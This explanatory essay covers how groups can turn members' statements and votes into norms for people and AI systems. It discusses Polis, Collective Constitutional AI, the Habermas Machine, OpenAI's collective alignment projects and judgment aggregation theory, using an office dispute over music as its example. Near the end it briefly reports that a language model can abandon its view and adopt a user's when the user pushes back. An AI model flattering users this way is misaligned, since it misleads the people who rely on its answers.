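If the office adds up the average ratings on each side, Rule A loses by 5.33 to 4.00, but only because its opponents listed two arguments, one of which nobody found convincing. If the office averages the ratings instead, Rule A wins by 4.00 to 2.67, but the opponents would have scored 3.33 if they had never mentioned gloom. A better rule is to ignore arguments rated below the midpoint of 3 and average the rest, so that neither side gains or loses by adding a weak argument. Rule A then wins by 4.00 to 3.33.

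None of the three calculations shows the division between the teams. With the weak argument excluded, the team of seven favours the rule by 4.29 to 2.86, and the team of two opposes it by 5.00 to 3.00. Ratings also measure how convincing an argument seems, not how much is at stake for the rater. A colleague who can't work without music and one who slightly prefers it might both give the argument about concentration a 5.

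From the debate, a drafter can learn that the request was about phone calls, which a vote on Rule A would not show. The drafter can then look for another rule that solves the problem. Rule B, which requires people to ask before playing music, would let anyone expecting a call object. A ban on music during calls would solve the problem more directly and let the team of two play music for the rest of the day.

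### Choosing a set of norms

A group that invites proposals may get far too many to consider one by one. Madrid's online portal for citizens had more than 2,000 when Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, studied how an authority could choose among them. (Consultations with real publics raise further problems.) They consider three relations between norms:

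- One norm generalises another if it covers everything that the other covers.
- Two norms are exclusive if they are incompatible.
- Two norms are substitutable if either would do the job of the other.

A set of norms is "sound" if it contains no incompatible or redundant norms. The program finds the sound set with the greatest "representation power". Each norm n has a score r(n) and a variable x(n), which is 1 if the norm is in the set and 0 otherwise, and the program maximises the sum of r(n)·x(n). For any two norms that can't both be in the set, a constraint requires their variables to add up to at most 1. Another constraint prevents the program from choosing all the special cases of a general norm, since the general norm would be simpler. The problem is NP-hard, but existing software can solve it. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues also extend it to account for what the norms cost and which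 moral values they support.

Their example is border control at an airport. The five candidate norms are that all passengers may cross freely, all must register their passports, all must fill in a form, locals must fill in the form, and visitors must fill in the form. Free crossing is mutually exclusive with registration and with requiring the form from everyone. Registration and requiring the form from everyone are substitutable, and requiring the form from everyone generalises the last two norms.

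The result depends on the scores. If a norm's score also counts the norms it generalises, the form for everyone scores 3 and wins. If every norm scores 1, several pairs tie for first with a total of 2. One of these pairs is contradictory, because it lets all passengers simply cross but requires locals to fill in a form. It still passes as sound because the example lists free crossing as incompatible with registration and with the form for everyone, but not with the form for locals. The program doesn't infer that free crossing also clashes with the narrower versions of the form, so someone has to record every such clash. If one is missed, a group could adopt rules that contradict each other even though each has a majority.

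The criteria don't include members' support, and the method can't simply use support as the score. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues require a general norm to score at least as high as any norm it covers, but narrower norms often get more support. In the office, six colleagues back Rule A, while all nine might accept a ban that applies only during calls.

If the office dropped this requirement and used support as the score, it could split Rule A into a ban during calls, with nine supporters, and a ban at all other times, with perhaps six. Rule B also has six supporters. It is incompatible with Rule A and with the ban at other times, but not with the ban during calls. The best set would then be Rule B plus the ban during calls, with a total support of 15. This seems a sensible outcome for the office, but adding up support favours sets with many rules. For example, two rules with five supporters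 each would beat a single rule with nine that was incompatible with both.

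## From thousands of public statements to a short list of rules

A program choosing among Madrid's 2,000 proposals would need each one written as a norm, along with a record of which norms clash. Large groups of people rarely write their contributions that way. They repeat each other, put several demands into one sentence or write something that isn't a rule. An organiser who wants a short list of rules has to collect statements, let people vote on them, pick those with enough support, merge the duplicates and rewrite the remaining statements as rules.

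### How Polis groups voters

Polis, an open-source web application from 2012, collects people's statements and their votes on them. The paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. An organiser posts a question and can add a few "seed" statements so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also submit their own statements for others to vote on. A civic platform in Taiwan used Polis to deliberate on how to regulate Uber and Airbnb.

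Few people vote on every statement, so the software picks the next one at random, giving more weight to statements that are new, already have support or help to distinguish between opinion groups.

The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, in which 1 means agree, −1 disagree and 0 pass. The software leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, to turn the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. People who have voted on few statements would end up near the centre, because their rows consist mostly of averages. The software corrects for this by moving them outwards. For example, it doubles the distance from the centre for someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements.

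A clustering algorithm then divides the map into two to five opinion groups, using the number that best puts similar people together and separates them from the others.

### The group-aware score

For each statement and each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member of the group would agree, using the formula (1 + agreements)/(2 + votes). The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted. A statement's "group-aware consensus" score is the product of its estimates across all groups. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

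The table applies the score to the two rules about music, with the two teams as the opinion groups.

| Rule | Team of seven | Team of two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no music aloud | (1 + 6)/(2 + 7) = 0.78 | (1 + 0)/(2 + 2) = 0.25 | 0.19 |
| B: ask before playing music | (1 + 4)/(2 + 7) = 0.56 | (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.75 | 0.42 |

Each rule has six supporters out of nine, but Rule B scores more than twice as high because a low estimate in any group lowers the product. A single vote also matters more in a small group. Rule B's score would drop to 0.28 if it lost one of its two supporters on the smaller team, but only to 0.33 if it lost one on the larger team.

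The score is good for ranking statements, but its absolute value is hard to interpret. A rule that all nine colleagues accept would score only 0.67, because the added numbers pull the estimates for small groups towards one half. A rule that nobody has voted on would score 0.25, more than Rule A does. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five.

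Polis also wouldn't have a record of who works on which team. It would infer the groups from votes on at least seven statements, so a member of the larger team who votes like the smaller one would be counted in the smaller group. If most of the statements were about parking, the groups would reflect opinions on parking, and the split over music might not show up in the score.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

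The best-known attempt to turn Polis votes into working rules is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. It builds on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A language model revises its own answers to fit the principles, then learns from AI-generated judgements about which of two answers fits them better. In this project, members of the public supplied the principles. As far as the researchers knew, the result was the first language model fine-tuned on principles from such a process.

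The 1,002 participants were representative of American adults by age, gender, income and geography, but not necessarily by race, which the survey company didn't track. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably improved the statements, but it also excluded people who know little about generative AI and may still be affected by it.

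The researchers provided 21 seed statements, seven of them based on principles in Anthropic's existing constitution. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused about what to propose. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

### The editorial steps between votes and rules

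The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, insults, nonsense and anything that training on a constitution couldn't achieve. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" for the last reason, because the model had no means of reporting anything. Removing such statements is sensible for training a model, but it discards a possibly popular answer if the aim is to find out what the public thinks a machine should do.

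The votes produced two opinion groups. Group-aware scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, and the effective cut-off for the public constitution was 0.723. This cut-off resulted from matching the length of Anthropic's constitution, not from a judgement about how much agreement a norm needs. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's document and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they expected training to work best on a document of similar length. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, the cut-off would have been lower.

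With two large groups, a score of 0.723 requires about 85% agreement in both, or complete agreement in one and 72% in the other. A bare majority in each group would score only about 0.25, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is a little unfair in describing the process as a kind of majority rule. However, people who rejected a principle do have to live with a model trained on it.

Next, three researchers independently merged similar statements, then settled their differences by discussion. For instance, they combined a statement about "thoughtful and truthful answers" with one about giving information "in an honest manner". This prevented an idea from gaining weight just because many people had submitted it, but it also produced statements that nobody had voted on.

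Finally, the researchers turned the statements into training instructions, changing as little as they could. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This small change means that respect is no longer obligatory. The instruction only ranks responses, so a model can satisfy it by choosing the milder of two insults.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge these choices and have published their data and code, so anyone can repeat the selection with a different cut-off or different editors. Some choices were unavoidable. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever designs a participatory procedure decides who takes part and how to resolve disagreements before any participant has authorised those decisions. The paper asks designers to disclose who they are, who gave them their mandate and to whom they answer. Designers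 still have discretion after disclosing this, but people can object to particular uses of it.

### What the public's principles changed

The public constitution shared about half of its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

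The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The standard model had a barely significant lead of 22 Elo points on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

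A further test compared the models' answers with Americans' answers to opinion polls. The public model matched them less well than the standard model did, by two to three percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the public model declined more often to give political opinions, in line with its principles on impartiality. People who hold strong opinions can still want a machine not to give any, so a community's norms for a machine may differ a lot from its members' own views and habits.

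None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) said that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. The 2024 results also come from models of Claude Instant 1.2's generation, which are long out of date, so the procedure is of more lasting interest than the scores.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis can rank only the statements that someone has submitted. If none of the nine colleagues proposes banning music during calls, the votes can't show that all nine would accept a ban. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained language models to draft statements that participants might jointly endorse. They named the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate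 under ideal conditions.

About five people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model used these opinions to draft many candidate "group statements", and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a voting rule under which near-identical statements don't split the vote. The participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the participants also ranked. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, attributes the groups' strong endorsement of the statements mainly to the simulated election.

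The experiments had 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as the mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement that the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals. Their statements averaged 105 words, compared with 126 for the machine's, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

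In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they liked it better only because they had put work into it, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which one version of the machine never saw the criticisms. Participants ranked that version's statements lower. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and the criticisms raised the weight of their opinions from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in the revised ones.

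The process also changed people's minds. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages for and against a position, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40, so the average gain is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. Agreement didn't change when participants only read and rated each other's opinions. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people demographically representative of the country, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

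Such shifts in opinion may be welcome to a group that wants to make a rule for itself. They would be a problem for a newcomer who wants to know the group's existing norms, because measuring the opinions would have changed them.

Endorsement of a group statement is also ambiguous, because people may endorse a statement for reporting a disagreement fairly (Tessler et al.). For example, all nine colleagues could endorse the statement that some of them need quiet and others work better with music, and still have no rule.

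The system did no fact-checking and ran on Chinchilla, a language model that was already old in 2024. Tessler and colleagues expected newer models to handle hundreds of participants, but tested groups of no more than five. According to the essay on the system, predicted rankings could be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would amount to miscounting their votes in the simulated election.

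### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later projects moved away from votes on general statements. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged specific cases to help improve the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. They disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

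The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched people's because of that training rather than the Spec. Running the model again without the Spec would help show how much of the agreement comes from the rules.

Where people and the ranking model disagreed, a researcher or another model proposed a change to the text. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Rules near the top of the document's hierarchy were less likely to change. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals expressed what they meant. The editors in *Collective Constitutional AI* at least started from sentences that people had voted on, whereas OpenAI had to infer general rules from rankings and reasons.

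*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, narrowed that gap by publishing the participants' own criteria for a good answer. Participants rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add new ones. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. A shorter version merges duplicates and keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. To test the criteria, the researchers showed new answers to 982 people, some of whom had taken part in the original study. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The shorter version matched the crowd's combined ranking on 76% of pairs of answers, and the full version on 75%.

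The short version loses almost no predictive accuracy, but it hides disagreement. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to stick to economics without moral or religious commentary, while others wanted Islamic context or a discussion of harm to women. The short version requires the answer to mention gender equality and drops the restriction to economics and the Islamic context.

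The full version's scoring formula gives individuals surprising influence. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and when someone added a criterion, only that person rated it. An added criterion that its author rated 10 therefore scores 10, which is more than the 8 scored by a criterion that 16 people rated 4 on average.

The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, first drafted a charter of 11 principles themselves and then surveyed Swiss residents about it (*Apertus*, 2025). Only 0.3% of responses expressed strong disagreement. A survey like this can detect unpopular principles but not ones the drafters left out.

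*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) automated most of the editing. A language model rewrote people's general statements about how AI should behave, and their reasons for preferring one answer to another, as candidate principles. Software grouped similar candidates, and the model summarised each group. For the general statements, the program selected the groups whose members were closest in meaning, as a stand-in for consensus. Closeness in meaning is a poor substitute for votes, because several people can express an unpopular idea in nearly the same words. Bell and colleagues say that their scores do not measure support and that stakeholders should discuss and ratify the result before anyone uses it.

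They compared their ten principles with ten that an older method had inferred from people's preferences alone, without their reasons. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 personally preferred the new list, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed no significant preference for either list's principles, so ratings of individual principles were a poor guide to which list people preferred.

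### Whether a vague sentence is a norm

Suppose the office votes on Rule C, "people should be considerate about noise". All nine colleagues agree, and the rule gets the maximum score of 0.67. It has a context (the office) and a status (obligatory), but the behaviour it requires is unclear. When someone switches on a radio, the colleague who wants silence and the one who wants music can both appeal to Rule C, so their agreement on the rule does not settle their disagreement about the radio.

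Selecting statements by agreement favours sentences like this, because the more precisely a rule describes what people must do, the more reasons they have to reject it. The ratings in *Beyond Preferences* fit this explanation. When people saw the principles one at a time, their average agreement was between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5 for both lists. But when Bell and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, the results differed. They judged that 37% of the answers from the model with the older list contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% for the other model. The researchers coded the answers themselves, but even a much smaller difference would show that people can approve of two lists about equally without foreseeing their different effects.

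The public constitution has the same problem. One of its principles favours the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible. The model trained on this constitution explained at length why scientists accept that the moon landing was real, and declined to answer political questions more often than the standard model did. Both behaviours fit the principle. But the participants never voted on which questions have an objective answer and which are matters of opinion, so that was decided during training.

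Vague principles still have some use. "Be respectful" rules out open abuse on any reading, and legal systems rely on general standards whose meaning courts work out case by case. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares choosing principles to writing laws and applying them to judging cases, and does not treat every ambiguous rule as a failure of the process. But courts publish their reasons, and the losing party can often appeal. When a language model applies "be respectful" to thousands of pairs of answers during training, the people who voted for the principle don't see how each choice was made.

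More specific rules would leave less to interpretation. *C3AI* cites research which found that a few general principles were enough to make a model relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. But specific rules make for a long list. Even the reduced version of *CoVal* has about four criteria for each of 986 prompts, or nearly 4,000 in total.

An organiser can test whether a short rule guides action by asking its supporters how it applies to specific cases. After the vote on Rule C, the office could ask all nine colleagues whether it allows a quiet radio at three in the afternoon, a speaker during someone's call, or headphones that others can hear. If they give the same answers, Rule C is a usable norm for those cases. If they split six to three over the radio, they have agreed on the rule's wording but not on whether it allows the radio. Beltoft and colleagues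 would let a constitution mark a provision as "underdetermined" when it deliberately leaves a matter open until someone has to apply it. If Rule C had that label, a newcomer would at least know to ask before switching on the radio.

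## What to do when members disagree

A six-to-three vote about the office radio doesn't show why the colleagues disagree. Some may have understood the question differently or pictured a different time of day, and others may not know what the office has already agreed. An organiser should find out the reason before counting votes, because voting is the wrong way to resolve most of these problems.

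### Kinds of disagreement

Researchers who collect people's judgements to train language software often get conflicting answers. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) traces the conflicts to ambiguous material, unclear instructions, and differences in what people know or how they understand their task. People can still disagree about what is right when none of these causes is present.

Disagreements caused by misunderstanding are the easiest to resolve. A colleague might reject Rule A, the ban on playing music aloud, because she thinks it covers the faint sound from headphones. She may want the same thing as the rule's supporters, so the organiser should reword the rule and ask again.

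Colleagues may also disagree because they have different contexts in mind. If one pictures a busy afternoon and another an evening when the room is nearly empty, the organiser should ask about each situation separately. Narrowing the context works best here because it can show that they already agree.

Some members deserve more weight because they know more. For example, someone who joined an office last week may not know that it settled the matter in the spring, so a long-serving colleague is a more reliable source on what it decided.

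In a moral conflict, members interpret the rule the same way, picture the same situation and know the same facts, but still disagree. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) notes that theories of value pluralism treat such disagreements as legitimate differences rather than mere errors. Weighting members by their competence would treat the dissenters as ignorant, and the test for a single culture doesn't always reveal this mistake. The group has to choose a decision rule or leave the matter open.

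Some evidence suggests that apparent disagreement often isn't real. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked three people to describe what potentially toxic Reddit comments imply. The annotators then reviewed 47 English comments to find out why their answers differed. Depending on the question, they had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments. Once they had corrected slips and allowed for more than one right answer, they agreed on at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining differences came from readings that each side accepted as valid. They attributed the difference purely to fundamental disagreement in at most 9% of the comments for any question.

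Moral conflict over norms could be much more common than this, because the annotators had already agreed on whether each of these comments was toxic, and they were interpreting comments, not deciding how people should behave. But their procedure would work in an office. Asking each dissenter for a reason and an example takes a few minutes and would expose the misunderstanding about headphones.

### Eight responses to a moral conflict

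Suppose the nine colleagues understand both rules the same way and still split as before. Rule A has six supporters, all from the team of seven. Rule B also has six supporters, four from the team of seven and both members of the team of two.

| Response | Rule A: no music aloud | Rule B: ask first | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it unregulated | not adopted | not adopted | colleagues who need quiet |
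| Majority of the office | passes, 67% | passes, 67% | the three who don't back whichever rule the office keeps |
| Supermajority of 75% | fails | fails | colleagues who need quiet |
| Weighted majority, with a fifth of a vote for each of the two | passes, 81% | passes, 59% | the team of two, since Rule A is ahead |
| Majority in every team | fails, 0 of 2 | passes, 4 of 7 and 2 of 2 | three members of the team of seven |
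| Separate norms | binds the team of seven | binds the team of two | the team of seven, who may hear music but not play it |
| Narrow the context | applies only during calls | not adopted | colleagues who want quiet between calls |
| Report the split | "6 of 9, but 0 of 2 in one team" | "6 of 9, with a majority in both teams" | anyone who has to act before the office decides |

Leaving the matter unregulated favours whoever benefits from the current situation, even though it may look neutral. In this office, people may play music unless a rule forbids it, so a high threshold for adopting a rule helps those who like music. If silence were already the custom, the same threshold would help those who want quiet.

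Weighting can produce almost any result. If each member of the team of two had two votes instead of a fifth of a vote, Rule B would lead by 73% to 55%. An organiser therefore needs a reason for the weights that doesn't depend on the result they produce. One possible reason is that a rule affects some members more strongly than others. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes 2023 research on judging whether statements are offensive. When the people a statement targets are a minority of the raters, the majority can be systematically wrong, and modelling the targeted group's own ratings recovers information that a simple count loses.

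Requiring a majority in every team protects the team of two, and the group-aware score in Polis has a similar purpose. But a majority in a team of two means both people, so either could block a rule that the other eight colleagues want. Separate norms for each team avoid such vetoes, but they work only if one team's behaviour hardly affects the other. Teams that share a room can have different dress codes, for example, but not different noise levels.

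Reporting the split is the best choice for a program that only describes the office. This resembles leaving belief uncommitted when evidence is missing, but here the evidence is complete and the members are divided.

Some conflicts are easier to settle if members can name an amount instead of voting yes or no. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) studies how to set a community standard by combining the ranges of behaviour that individuals would tolerate. One property it considers is strategyproofness, meaning that nobody can gain by misstating their range.

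Suppose the colleagues name the loudest volume they would accept on a dial from 0 to 100, and their answers are 0, 0, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 70 and 80. The average is 30 and the median is 20. If the two who like loud music both claim to accept 100, the average rises to about 36 but the median stays at 20, so they gain nothing by exaggerating if the group uses the median. A volume of 20 is still louder than three people said they would accept, but a compromise on volume will probably cause less resentment than a ban that passes by a narrow margin.

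### Protecting minorities

Some rules do much more harm than a bad rule about music. Suppose six of the nine colleagues vote to ban religious dress at work. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that simple surveys and weighted votes can't justify conclusions that restrict fundamental rights. *Position* (2026) adds that majorities have historically endorsed discriminatory norms, and that a legitimate process doesn't guarantee good norms. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) raises the related worry that, if reasonable people disagree about norms, building one side's norms into an AI system may give some people illegitimate authority over others.

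Requiring a majority in every team would not reliably prevent the ban on religious dress. If the only colleague who wears such dress works on the team of seven, the other six can outvote them, and the other team may not object. Protection that depends on subgroups fails anyone whose subgroup the organiser didn't identify, or who is a minority of one. Individual rights avoid this problem because they don't require the holder to belong to a recognised group.

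One objection to protecting rights is that someone has to decide what counts as a right, and may get it wrong. A majority can vote the protection away, and letting a designer decide takes some control over the norms from the members. A short, hard-to-change list of protected matters seems better than a long list or none. It would cover religious dress but not the radio, leaving most ordinary norms to the group.

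### Majorities that contradict themselves

Under simple majority voting, the office passes both Rule A and Rule B, although they are incompatible. This is possible because some colleagues would accept either. If each colleague could vote for only one, the rules couldn't both win, because any two majorities share at least one member.

When members vote on three connected questions, the majority answers can contradict each other even if every member is consistent. Suppose three people who share a smart assistant have to decide whether it must notify guests before recording them.

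| | Guests count as members | If guests count as members, they must be notified | Guests must be notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | yes | yes | yes |
| Second person | yes | no | no |
| Third person | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Nobody has made a mistake. The second person counts guests as members but doesn't think membership entitles them to notice. The third thinks members are entitled to notice but doesn't count guests as members. Yet the majority accepts two statements and rejects what follows from them, so a machine given all three majority verdicts would have contradictory instructions.

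List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this problem affects far more than majority voting. Their theorem concerns any procedure that turns the judgements of two or more people into judgements for the group. It assumes that the agenda contains at least two separate propositions, their conjunction ("both are true") and the negation of that conjunction. Other logical connections, such as "if", lead to similar results. Each person's judgements must have three properties:

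- They are complete, so the person accepts either each proposition or its negation.
- They are consistent, so the person never accepts both.
- They are deductively closed, so the person accepts every proposition on the agenda that follows from the others they accept.

By the theorem, no procedure can guarantee group judgements with the same three properties if it also meets three conditions. Universal domain requires the procedure to work for every possible combination of such individual judgements. Anonymity requires it to ignore who holds which view. Systematicity requires the group's verdict on each proposition to depend only on the members' judgements about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

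The example about guests shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or neither. Three propositions have two supporters each: that guests count as members, the "if" statement, and that guests need not be notified. The group must therefore accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their opposites, including that guests don't count as members and that the "if" statement is false. But in the logic that List and Pettit use, the "if" statement is false only when guests do count as members and need not be notified, so these opposites also contradict each other.

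The theorem doesn't weaken the case for majority voting on a single yes/no question. In a companion paper also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit recall that Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only procedure for choosing between two options that meets a short list of attractive conditions, such as giving all votes equal weight. Majority voting is also guaranteed to give consistent results on some groups of questions. According to *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014), these are the groups in which every contradictory set of positions includes a position that contradicts itself or two that contradict each other. The guest example fails this test because the majority's three verdicts are contradictory together, but any two of them are compatible.

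Contradictions can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. A community that adopts norms one at a time, as complaints come in, runs the same risk, so it should check each new norm against the whole rulebook, including combinations of three or more norms.

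### Ways out and what they sacrifice

The group can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion from the results. The assistant must then notify guests, because majorities accept that guests count as members and that members are entitled to notice. This gives up systematicity, since the group ignores the votes on the conclusion. The group can even adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. In List and Pettit's example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Two believe the danger is serious, two believe the measure would work, and two believe the loss is bearable. Each employee denies one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but the group must still make it because each premise has a majority.

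Whoever selects the premises also has a lot of power. If the three people vote on whether guests count as members and whether guests must be notified, the majority says yes to the first and no to the second, so the group has to conclude that being a member doesn't entitle a guest to notice. Voting only on the conclusion avoids having to choose premises but leaves the group without agreed reasons. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) considers this perhaps sufficient in law but unacceptable for judgement aggregation in general. Norms need the reasons too, because a machine given only the conclusion that guests need not be notified can't work out what to do about contractors.

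Another solution is to choose the consistent set of judgements nearest to the members' own. The Kemeny rule, which *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) describes, counts the judgements on which a candidate set differs from each member's and picks the set with the lowest total. In the guest example, the three people's own sets tie with a total of four, because each differs from each of the other two on two judgements. The only other consistent set has a total of five, so the group would need a tie-breaker.

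Larger groups are less likely to have a tie. Suppose seven of nine members accept that guests count as members, six accept the "if" statement, and five reject notification. The Kemeny rule selects the nearest consistent set, which here requires notification, because overruling the weakest majority, five to four, changes the fewest judgements. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) shows that another distance rule, which minimises the greatest distance from any single member, can overrule majorities that were already consistent. A group might still prefer that rule to avoid leaving anyone very far from the result.

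Finally, the group can adopt only propositions with very strong support and leave the rest undecided. List and Pettit cite a theorem by List that contradictions are impossible if each of k propositions needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. With three propositions, the threshold is more than two thirds, so fewer than a third of the members reject each accepted proposition. At least one member therefore accepts all of them, and that member's judgements are consistent.

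In the group of three, no verdict gets more than two thirds of the votes, so the assistant gets no instructions. In the group of nine, only the statement that guests count as members passes. The threshold rises with the number of connected propositions, reaching 90% for ten and 95% for twenty. List and Pettit warn that a group that can act only on such wide agreement would usually get nothing done. But a program that reports norms doesn't have to act, and gaps in its report accurately show what the community hasn't settled. A group that needs a working rule is better off agreeing on the premises beforehand and, if it overrides a vote on the conclusion, publishing that vote.

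Two further solutions relax the other conditions. One gives a chairperson the power to resolve contradictions, which violates anonymity. The other is discussion, which may help by making some combinations of views less likely, and so relaxes universal domain. Majority voting is consistent if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, for each proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The majority's verdicts then match those of the person in the middle. The three people in the guest example can't be lined up this way, and discussion wouldn't necessarily change that.

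### Keeping disagreement in the data

Machine learning researchers face similar choices when they train language models on people's ratings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) points out that common training methods compress everyone's preferences into one score and so act as voting rules, with the defects that voting theory has identified.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers to gender-related prompts. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. For each method, the researchers fine-tuned seven models on the resulting toxicity ratings and used another model to score how toxic the fine-tuned models'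 output was.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging did almost as well, so the experiment is weak evidence against averaging and stronger evidence against discarding ratings. Some of the differences may come from the amount of training data, because keeping every rating provides about three ratings per answer, while requiring unanimity removes most of the answers. The experiment also measured only toxicity, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent minorities better.

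Averages are a bigger problem if the aim is to find out what a community thinks. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 51,776 judgements from other users. They asked language models about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgements, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with the users' share. The two shares were close where people largely agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, they differed by about 34 percentage points for the GPT models and 30 for a panel of different models, and even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time.

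The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most frequent values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Prompting the models with sets of values drawn from people's reasons improved the match by 64.3%. The forum's users aren't a representative community and the models are no longer recent, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The results still suggest that anyone who uses a model in place of a survey should check it on divisive questions, where errors are most likely and matter most.

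Summaries can lose minority views as well. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that language models' summaries systematically underrepresent minority perspectives and vary with the order of the contributions. A drafter who relies on a summary of the office's debate might never learn that the team of two needs music to concentrate.

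Researchers disagree about what it means to preserve disagreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes three versions from earlier work. A model can present the range of reasonable views, answer from a chosen perspective, or give each answer as often as people in the population would. In the office, a program of the third type would tell six out of nine newcomers that they should accept a ban on music and tell the other three that they should not. This would be useful for simulating the office, but it would be bad advice because a newcomer needs to hear both views and how many people hold each. The paper adds that a model can cover a wide range of views and still switch to a user's view when the user pushes back, so it also has to keep the disagreement visible during a conversation.

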